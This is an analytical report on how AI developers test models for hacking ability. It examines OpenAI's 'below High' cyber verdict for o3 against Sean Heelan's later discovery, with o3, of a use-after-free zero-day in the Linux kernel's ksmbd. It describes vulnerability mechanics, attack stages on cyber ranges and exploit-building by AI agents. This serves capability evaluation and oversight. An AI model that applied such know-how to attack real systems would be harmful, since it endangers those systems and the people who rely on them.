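# Judging developers' cyber capability verdicts against what outsiders later found with the same models

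## How AI models are tested for hacking ability before release

Before releasing a new AI model, the large developers test how well it can attack computer systems. A model that can break into networks could help an unskilled person carry out an attack that once took an expert, and let an expert attack many more targets at once. Developers report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its safety tests. The card usually also gives a conclusion, here called the verdict, about how capable the model is at cyberattack. The verdict matters because developers' own policies call for stronger safeguards when a model's capability reaches a set threshold.

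Developers have often judged their models to be below the threshold, but this is no longer true of the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", a level in its safety policy. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

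### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. FFmpeg, a free video decoder that nearly every major video service relies on, had one for sixteen years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it. The decoder numbers the sections of each picture and reserves one number to mean that no section is there. Ordinary videos have a handful of sections per picture, so the reserved number never comes up. But if a picture has a very large number of sections, one of them gets the reserved number, and the decoder writes data outside its allotted memory and crashes. Human reviewers had missed the flaw, and so had fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random files and check for crashes.

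The flaw was at first a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day is a publicly known flaw whose fix many users have not yet installed.

An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit because it lets an attacker misplace only a few bytes. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are separate skills, and a model can be good at only one. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment.

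Even a working exploit may gain the attacker very little, because modern software has several layers of protection. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into "exploit primitives" (small illicit abilities, such as reading off-limits memory) and combine these into a complete attack.

An operation against an organisation takes more than a working exploit. An intruder who controls one office computer still has to learn what else is on the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the data worth stealing, ideally without being detected. Some operations don't need a zero-day, because a stolen password or an unpatched N-day is enough. A model that finds a new flaw has therefore shown ability at only one of the steps from flaw to exploit to operation, and its ability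 at the others still has to be measured.

### Question sets, challenges and simulated networks

The easiest test to run is a set of computer security questions with known answers. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. This prediction does not cover real attacks, which are not drawn from the set, and the model can answer the questions without operating a computer.

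A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking exercise, borrowed from human competitions, with a planted weakness and a hidden string, the flag, that proves success. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues collected 40 CTFs from four competitions. One is a website whose published code accidentally includes a username and password. A second login check protects the account, but it is also flawed, and the model must find and combine both mistakes to retrieve the flag. The team measured each challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024 the best models, working without hints, solved no challenge that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

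Scores have risen steeply since. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, has its own CTFs in graded levels of difficulty. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate for the model at the expert level. A year earlier, no model had completed any task at that level. AISI also pointed out that even expert CTFs test particular skills in isolation. Another reason CTFs are easier than real software is that whoever attempts one knows there is a weakness to find, and the flag confirms whether the attempt worked.

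Some tests cover only the middle of the attack chain. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 known vulnerabilities and measured how often it could build an exploit from them. A high score on that test isn't evidence that the model could have found the vulnerabilities itself.

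Cyber ranges are the tests that most closely resemble a real operation. A range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the stages: reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, movement between machines, reverse engineering, and finally the removal of sensitive data from a protected database. Testers can give partial credit for the steps completed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole path. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

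In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Defenders can greatly reduce attackers' success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended ranges and 0–55% of the time when AI agents defended them. Those tests used other networks and models, so they don't show how much defenders would lower a score on The Last Ones.

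AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and none for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

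*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about Zero Energy, including that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team or incident responders. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal systems more easily than the designers intended.

### What a harness does

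A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it work in repeated steps. Many authors call this a scaffold.

Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness to look for zero-days. It starts an isolated environment, without internet access, that contains a program and its source code, and gives the model a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. The model reads some of the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and writes a command, for instance to run the program on a certain input. The harness executes the command and returns the result as text. If the program did not crash, the model might revise its guess, add debugging code and try again. This continues until the model either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a demonstration. Another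 copy of the model then reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

The harness's designer decides which tools the model gets, how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it may use, and what happens when the record of its work grows too long for the model to take in at once. AISI's harness for The Last Ones, for example, condenses the older part of the record and continues. These choices can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

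### Counting attempts

The same model in the same harness may fail a task on Monday and solve it on Tuesday, because its output varies from run to run. Testers therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

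pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

In practice nobody knows p. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, which suggests 10%, but one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1% to over 40%. Putting the observed rate straight into the formula also introduces an error, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed: the result comes out too low on average. The paper's remedy is to run n attempts, at least as many as k, count the c successes, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would include a success:

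1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For Kimi K3's ten attempts and k = 5, the formula gives 50%, while the shortcut gives 41%. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists from fewer than k attempts, so ten attempts are too few to give one for pass@100.

The simple formula also assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that no attempt influences another. A benchmark average breaks the first assumption because tasks differ in difficulty. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model solves three tasks with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%. The average is 53%, which the formula converts to a near-certain success rate after 20 attempts. The true figure is about 67%, because the model still almost always fails the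 hardest task.

Attempts influence one another when they start from a shared plan or when the harness passes notes from an earlier attempt to a later one. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file to examine so that hundreds of copies would not find the same bug. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the team noted that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Anyone judging the result therefore also needs to know about the other 999 runs.

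### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do that task under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on capability. They argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound, because no one has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out everything a model can do. Their main example is Project Naptime, in which Google researchers gave an existing model a new harness and multiplied its score on a published benchmark. Getting a model to show its full ability, through tools, prompts, attempts or further training, is called elicitation.

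A model can fail a task for many reasons besides a lack of ability. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 35% probability of failing ten times in a row by chance. The token budget may also be too small. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model. The model may also refuse the task because its safeguards are working, which is why AISI had them switched off for Zero Energy. Sometimes the task itself is broken, which Anthropic says is the usual explanation when a frontier model scores 0% over a hundred attempts.

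Where a model fails also matters. Mythos Preview at first could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Failures are still some evidence of a model's limits. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range carry some weight because two later models solved it, so the task was possible. Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, for misuse by people, testers don't need to find a model's full potential, only to get more out of it than attackers could. The two authors doubted that the tests of 2024 met even that standard. Outsiders' findings are direct evidence of whether tests meet it, since outsiders work with roughly what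 an attacker would have.

A pass can also mislead, because a model may solve a published problem by remembering the answer from its training data. This is partly why Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days, which nobody had written about. A pass on a range without defenders doesn't show how the model would fare against a company that has them.

A below-threshold verdict rests largely on what a model failed to do, which is weaker evidence than what it succeeded in doing. Outsiders sometimes do better with the same model, as when a researcher used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. Such a result may mean that the developer used a poor harness, stopped too early or relied on a faulty benchmark. But the outsider may have supplied much of the skill, or the find may fall short of what the threshold describes, in which case the verdict may have been right.

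## Reading the verdict: which threshold, which tests, which pass mark

When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, it said in one sentence of their joint system card that neither model met the "High" threshold for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2025). To check such a verdict, a reader has to separate the threshold, which describes a dangerous ability in words, from the tests, which produce scores, and then examine how the developer decided from the scores whether the model fit the description. That decision depends on a pass mark, the score at which the developer would have concluded that the model met the threshold.

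### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds, in December 2023, with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated one day before the o3 card. It dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical part in the company's safety work. "Below High" therefore covers every model from one that cannot hack at all to one that only just misses the threshold.

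In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (the operations clause) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations (the vulnerability clause). Either is enough, so a developer has to rule out both to judge a model "below High".

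The Critical threshold is far more demanding. With tools but no human help, the model must find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Critical threshold in September 2026.

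*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. It is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether that would count. The definition says a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, which suggests there are other ways, but it lists none.

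Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". Uplift is the extra help a model gives human attackers compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the threshold when its uplift with high-impact attacks is enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that made skilled intruders much faster without replacing them could cross this threshold and arguably stay below OpenAI's. Google also has a lower tier for risks that are significant but not yet severe. It covers weapons such as biological ones and AI systems undermining human control, but does not yet cover cyberattacks.

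Meta starts from the damage. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced its current policy in April 2026. In that policy, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is "high" risk if its release could substantially contribute to any of several threat scenarios. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would make a scenario possible that nothing else could and Meta had no way to reduce the risk. The cyber scenarios are:

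- a break-in that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss, at an organisation with security typical of its kind
- automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in popular software that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find
- fraud and scams on a greatly enlarged scale

For each scenario, the AI must also make the attack significantly cheaper or faster. The month of expert work is the only measure of difficulty in any of these companies' cyber thresholds. Outsiders can check a particular flaw against it, since security experts can at least estimate how long the flaw would have taken them to find.

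Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one for automated research and development. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but nothing in the table determines what it should conclude when it publishes a verdict on that ability. The company says it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents, which might contain a cyber threshold.

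### What OpenAI tested on o3

OpenAI's card for o3 reports two cyber tests that OpenAI ran itself. For one, OpenAI collected more than 100 publicly available CTFs, and an in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels by the knowledge they required. Every collegiate and professional challenge required the model to chain at least two exploitation steps. The model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools, through a harness that let it run commands. OpenAI reported only the results without web browsing, since a model with a browser could look up the answers.

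The team ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. On this measure, o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones, while o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%.

Pass@12 is a generous measure. Under the standard formula, a challenge that the model solved in one of 16 runs counts as 75% solved, and two successes in 16 count as 95%. OpenAI wrote that it took the metric "over the best set of rollouts", which may mean its scoring was even more generous. The 59% therefore shows roughly how many professional challenges o3 could solve at least occasionally, but is a poor guide to how reliably it solved them. Pass@12 is a sensible choice for a safety test, since an attacker can try again.

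The other test was a cyber range with two scenarios. The first simulated the network of a small online retailer. The model started with access to one machine and had to reach sensitive data in cloud storage by exploiting known types of weakness, without being told where they were. The second scenario, which OpenAI deliberately made easier, had only two machines. The model had to get from one to the other and gain administrator rights there.

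Each scenario came in three versions. In the normal version, the model received the goal and a login key. In another, it also received hints amounting to a rough plan. In the most assisted version, it received solver code (part of a program that carries out the attack). OpenAI ran 30 trials of each version of the retailer scenario and 16 of each version of the small one.

Neither o3 nor o4-mini solved either scenario in the normal version or with hints. With solver code, both models solved both scenarios fairly reliably. On the retailer network, OpenAI recorded little progress without help and much more with hints, which identified the components that mattered and their rough order. On the small network, o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone without help and failed only at exploiting the final flaw.

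Pattern Labs, an outside company, also tested the models on its own challenges. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate was 51% at evading detection, 29% in simulated network attacks and 29% at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Pattern Labs found that o3 sometimes treated a minor setback as a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. The company concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

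On Pattern Labs' vulnerability challenges, o4-mini scored 34%, slightly better than o3, although o3 had clearly beaten it on OpenAI's CTFs. With so few challenges, the difference may be chance. Even so, two tests of much the same skill ranked the models in opposite orders, which is a reason not to treat either one as a measure of the whole skill.

### From the scores to "below High"

OpenAI said it reached its verdict because neither model could "sufficiently succeed" in the professional CTFs and neither could solve the range scenarios without solver code. It concluded from the range results that the models did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations.

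The range results are fairly good evidence on the operations clause, which concerns reasonably hardened targets. A model that cannot get through a small network with a planted route, even with a rough plan, is unlikely to complete a whole operation against a better-protected network.

OpenAI's case is much weaker for the vulnerability clause. A range built from known weaknesses gives little evidence of whether a model can discover unknown ones, so OpenAI has to rely mainly on the CTFs, whose flaws are planted. Neither of OpenAI's own tests involved looking for new vulnerabilities in software that people actually use. o3's score was not low either, since it solved more than half of the professional challenges, and whether that is "sufficient" depends entirely on the pass mark.

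OpenAI's framework describes pass marks of a kind, called "indicative thresholds". These are scores that the company sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI wrote in the card that it compared the CTF results with the framework's thresholds, but neither the card's cyber results nor the framework's account of its testing method gives the number.

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that OpenAI had not said what performance would indicate dangerous capabilities, so outsiders could not tell how far o3 was from the threshold. He also noted that Deep Research, an earlier OpenAI agent that browses the web to write reports, had scored 70% on the professional CTFs without internet access. In April 2025, OpenAI maintained that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks. If the challenges were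 the same, either the pass mark was above 70% or exceeding it was not enough to change the verdict. Stein-Perlman thought this part of the problem would be easy to fix, because companies would only have to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

OpenAI could reply that, under its framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes the determination, and test scores inform its decision without dictating it. OpenAI describes this as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The committee may also ask for a "deep dive", such as a study with human experts, before it decides. There is a good case for such discretion, since a fixed score on public CTFs could mislead, for instance if the model remembered solutions from its training data. But discretion doesn't explain why this committee found this evidence sufficient.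 Stein-Perlman's criticism therefore establishes that outsiders could not check the reasoning, though it leaves open whether the verdict was correct.

Other developers leave the same gap. Google sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the real threshold, but its framework gives no numbers for them. If a model sets off an alert and Google judges that it is still far from the real threshold, the company may adjust the alert threshold. That may be reasonable when a test has become too easy, but outsiders who don't know the old mark cannot tell whether the new one is justified. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the policy, complains more broadly that the policy relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has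 passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, also acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and to evaluate.

### Whether a lower bound can show that an ability is absent

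In the same card, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", because more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different harness might bring out behaviour that the tests had missed. It said that better elicitation on the CTFs "could substantially increase observed performance". A lower bound is weak support for a verdict that the models are below a threshold.

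A simplified model makes the difficulty clear. Suppose that capability lies on a single scale. Let m be the level the tests measured, c the level that a capable attacker could get from the model, and T the threshold. If the tests give a lower bound, they establish that

c ≥ m

The verdict, however, is that c < T. This does not follow from m < T, because c could lie anywhere above m. The developer also needs a limit, g, on how much the tests could have missed. If c is at most m + g, the verdict holds whenever

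m + g < T

OpenAI published m but did not publish T as a score. It did not estimate g, warning only that the increase could be substantial.

A lower bound can therefore support a claim that a capability is absent, but only with evidence that the elicitation gap is small compared with the distance to the threshold. Some of that evidence comes from the effort put into the tests. OpenAI used versions of the models trained not to refuse, and tried different prompts and harnesses "where relevant". Under its framework, OpenAI aims to use the best harnesses available at the time to approximate what the attackers it has in mind could extract. To show that it had come close, OpenAI could have reported how much each improvement raised the scores and whether they were still rising when it stopped.

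How much help a model needs also helps show how far it is from the threshold. On the retailer network, hints were not enough and only solver code led to success, so an attacker's harness would have had to contribute more than a rough plan. This suggests a large gap to the threshold. The gap was much smaller on the small network, where o4-mini came within one step of the goal without help. The CTFs provide no comparable evidence, because OpenAI reported no results with graded help.

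The number of attempts also limits what can be inferred. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 30 trials of a scenario about 21% of the time, and all 16 runs of a CTF about 44% of the time. A confidence interval may hide this. OpenAI calculates its intervals by resampling the model's own attempts, and cautions that they can be too narrow when success rates are close to zero. If all 30 attempts fail, every resample contains only failures, so the interval is exactly 0%.

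Meta has the harder goal of finding an upper bound on a model's risk before safeguards. It says it assesses risk with "maximum elicitation in mind", using the harness and tools available in the planned deployment. The upper bound therefore applies only to that deployment, and outsiders who later build a better harness may exceed it.

The wording of a verdict determines how much evidence it needs. "The model meets the threshold" needs only a high enough lower bound on capability. "The model does not meet the threshold" also needs a limit on the elicitation gap. OpenAI used an intermediate wording for Astra in August 2026, before it had settled on a rating, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. A developer can justify that statement without knowing the exact size of the gap, and can then prepare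 safeguards while testing continues. OpenAI had already moved in this direction by December 2025, when it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### Questions to put to a verdict

- Which policy, and which version of it, contains the threshold? Does it have a threshold for cyberattack at all?
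- Does the threshold concern what the model can do alone, or how much it helps a person? If it offers alternatives joined by "or", which test covers each one?
- What score would have led to the opposite verdict, and did the developer fix that score before running the tests?
- How many attempts did the model get, in what harness, and were the scores still rising when the testers stopped?
- Where the model failed, how much help did it need to succeed?
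- Can the scores be compared with those in earlier cards? Axios gives GPT-5's result on a CTF exercise in August 2025 as 27%, less than half of o3's 59% on the professional challenges. Before taking that as a decline, a reader would need to know whether the challenges and the scoring had stayed the same.
- Is the developer claiming that the model lacks the ability, or only that its tests did not find it?

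## Recording the find: o3 and a zero-day in the Linux kernel

In May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3, the security researcher Sean Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how the model had found a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. (CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Comparing this find with OpenAI's "below High" verdict requires knowing what Heelan gave o3, how often it tried, how often it was wrong, and how much of the work he did himself. He published most of this.

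Heelan had been looking by hand for flaws in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that lets computers share files over a network. When o3 came out, he used the flaws he had already found as a quick test of the model, and o3 found the zero-day during that test.

### The test on a known flaw

Heelan began with CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free flaw, in which a program frees memory but later uses it again by mistake. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker chose. In this case, ksmbd could free the memory holding a user's details during a login and then keep using it.

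To find the flaw, a model had to work out when ksmbd frees this memory, notice that it doesn't always put a new record in place, and realise that other code may still use the old one. Heelan thought this was difficult but not extremely difficult, because he could have explained the whole thing to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, or 27,000 tokens. This was the code that handles a login request and the functions it calls, up to three calls deep, along with the code that receives requests and closes connections. He chose a depth of three because it was just enough to include everything relevant to the flaw, which someone who did not know about the flaw could not have judged.

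In the prompt, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, outlined how ksmbd works and what attacks it faces, and urged the model to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. He had not tested whether these instructions helped, and compared writing them to saying a prayer.

Heelan ran the same request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. He describes "the remaining 28 reports" as false positives, which brings the total to 102. He may have counted reports rather than runs for the last figure, in which case a run with two reports would count twice, but he doesn't explain the difference.

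Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan took this to mean that o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but the evidence for that is weak. If the two models were equally good, their 11 successful runs would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 by chance about one time in five.

### The flaw nobody had reported

Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of request that ksmbd handles, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. He wanted to know whether a tool could hand the model whole files, without selecting code for each type of request. In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw only once. But in the output of another run, Heelan came across a report of a similar flaw, CVE-2025-37899, that was new to him.

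When a user logs in, ksmbd keeps a record of who they are, and two connections can share the same login. If the user logs off on one connection, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish and then frees the memory holding the record. It doesn't wait for the other connection, where a request may still be using the record. Depending on the timing, the server may crash, or it may use memory that now holds something else, which could let an attacker corrupt the kernel's memory.

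o3's report also showed Heelan a mistake of his own. His proposed fix for the known flaw was to mark the record as gone immediately after freeing it. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record in the brief gap between the two steps. Heelan knew about shared logins and had used them to trigger an earlier flaw in ksmbd, but he hadn't thought of them here. When he reread o3's reports on the known flaw, he saw that some made the same mistake and others had recognised the problem.

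Heelan's patch to *ksmbd* (2025) deleted the four lines that freed the record at logoff. It entered the kernel's code on April 25, nine days after o3's release, so the find took place within those nine days. The fix took longer to reach some users of older versions. In November 2025, Nazar Kalashnikov was still proposing to add it to the kernel's 6.6 series.

From Heelan's account, we know only that o3 found the new flaw in at least one of 100 runs. Simon Willison, in his post on *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gives the rate as 1 in 100. That is a natural reading because Heelan mentions only one such report, but Heelan doesn't say whether he searched the other runs for the flaw.

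He estimates the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50 "in this case", but doesn't give the counts behind it. On the 3,300 lines, o3 had produced 8 true reports and 28 false ones, a ratio of 1 to 3.5. Giving the model more code made it less likely to find the known flaw and, if the two ratios are comparable, also made its reports much less reliable.

### What the expert supplied

Heelan used almost no harness. He sent the request directly to o3, which had no tools and could not run the code or test its guesses. His software only repeated the request and saved the answers. OpenAI had given o3 much more to work with in its own hacking tests, including a Linux machine with common security tools. A better harness therefore cannot explain why Heelan got a result that OpenAI had not reported.

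Heelan's main contribution was his expertise. He chose a target where he had already found flaws, told o3 which class of bug to look for, and selected the code. Then he recognised the one true report among dozens of false ones.

The choice of code gave o3 less of a hint about the new flaw than about the known one. The 12,000 lines covered all the request types, and nothing indicated that logging off deserved special attention. The code was still a promising place to look, because Namjae Jeon's earlier patch to *ksmbd* had repaired a related timing problem in the same logoff code. A message from the kernel maintainer greg k-h (2024) dates that patch to October 2024.

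Recognising the true report may have been the hardest part to replace. At 50 false reports for each true one, a person who took half an hour to check each report would spend about 25 hours on false alarms to find one real flaw. Someone who didn't know ksmbd might reject the real one too. A commenter on Heelan's post argued that, technically, Heelan had made the discovery himself while reviewing the model's false positives. Heelan, who did the filtering himself in this experiment, replied that a model could produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if some mechanism filtered it out.

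The experiment cannot show how much the different kinds of help mattered, because Heelan did not remove them one at a time. For example, he could have run o3 on the same code without naming the class of bug, or asked someone unfamiliar with ksmbd to sort the reports.

A later experiment changed several of these conditions at once. In the summer of 2025, noperator, in *slice*, tried to find Heelan's known flaw, CVE-2025-37778, more reliably. A conventional code-analysis program searched about 26,400 lines of ksmbd and flagged 1,722 possible use-after-free flaws. Limiting call depth to three, as Heelan had, left 217. OpenAI's smaller model GPT-5 mini reduced these to 9, and GPT-5 examined the 9 and reported only the correct one. The process found the flaw in all 10 runs, at an average cost of $3.35.

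The improvement from o3's 8% to this 100% should not be credited entirely to GPT-5. The analysis program had done much of the searching, and noperator, who knew about the flaw, had broadened the program's search until it caught a valid case. The experiment shows that GPT-5 and the program together worked well on this flaw, but separating the new model's contribution would require running o3 in the same setup.

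### A flaw without an exploit

Heelan did not report building an exploit for CVE-2025-37899, or having o3 build one. According to o3's report, the flaw would let an attacker run any code inside the kernel, but nobody demonstrated this in the experiment.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three official severity scores for the flaw, each out of 10, and they differ widely. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gives a preliminary 4.7 because it judges that the attack is difficult, requires access to the machine itself and can only disrupt the service. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gives 7.8. The score from cve.org is 8.8, based on an easy attack over the network that could also expose and alter data. The experiment did not settle how severe the flaw is, so calling it "critical" or "minor" in a record of the find would go beyond the evidence.

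Flaws of this kind can be hard to exploit. The security company Doyensec built an exploit for a different ksmbd flaw. Its *ksmbd* (2025) explains that the team first tried several use-after-free flaws, which have a reputation for being exploitable, but set them aside for more predictable ones because many depended on precise timing. CVE-2025-37899 also depends on timing. It may still be exploitable, but finding it left a substantial part of an attacker's work undone.

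This distinction is easy to lose when people retell a find. A vulnerability tracker lists the files that accompany Heelan's post under the heading *CVE-2025-37899 PoC*. "PoC" stands for proof of concept and usually means code that triggers a flaw. Heelan describes the files as "artefacts for blog post" and says in the post that they include the prompts.

Heelan later tested exploit-building with other models. In January 2026, he reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had built more than 40 exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He gave the agents tools and a way to test their work, and a program checked whether each exploit achieved its goal. Because the target, harness and generation of models were different, this result is no evidence that o3 could have exploited the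 ksmbd flaw.

### How many attempts a find takes

Heelan's success rates translate into pass@12, the measure OpenAI used for o3's capture-the-flag challenges. Each of his runs started afresh from the same input, so the simple formula for repeated attempts is reasonable.

On the 3,300 lines, o3 found the known flaw in 8% of runs. The chance of finding it at least once in 12 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.08)^12 ≈ 63%

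On the 12,000 lines the rate was 1%, and the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.01)^12 ≈ 11%

To get back to 63%, a tester would need about 100 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

At a 1% success rate, all 16 of the runs that OpenAI gave each challenge would fail about 85% of the time.

These figures are rough because each rate is estimated from only 100 runs. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%, which puts the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts between 35% and 86%. One success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from close to zero to about 5%.

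The calculation also concerns one particular flaw, and an attacker may settle for any flaw. If a program contained 20 flaws and a model had an independent 1% chance of finding each one in a given run, it would find at least one in about 18% of runs. Similarly, Heelan was measuring how often o3 found one flaw when it reported another. The 1% rate for the known flaw is therefore a poor guide to how often o3 would find something new in ksmbd, and an even poorer guide for other software.

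More attempts also produce more false reports. Without a flag to show which attempt succeeded, someone has to check the reports from all 100 runs or build a tool to do it.

### A checklist for recording a find

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, list seven things that affect a result: the software and task, the information supplied, the model, its tools, the method of checking answers, the budget and the human help. They argue that two scores are directly comparable only if any differences in these are controlled or explicitly analysed. For a vulnerability, the record also needs the hits, the false alarms and whether anyone built an exploit. Applied to Heelan's new flaw, it looks like this:

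| What to record | CVE-2025-37899 |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | o3; Heelan gives no dated version or reasoning setting |
| Material supplied | About 12,000 lines covering all of ksmbd's request types |
| Prompt | Public; asked for use-after-free flaws and described ksmbd |
| Harness and tools | Direct requests to the model; no tools |
| Attempts | 100 |
| Hits | At least 1; exact number unknown |
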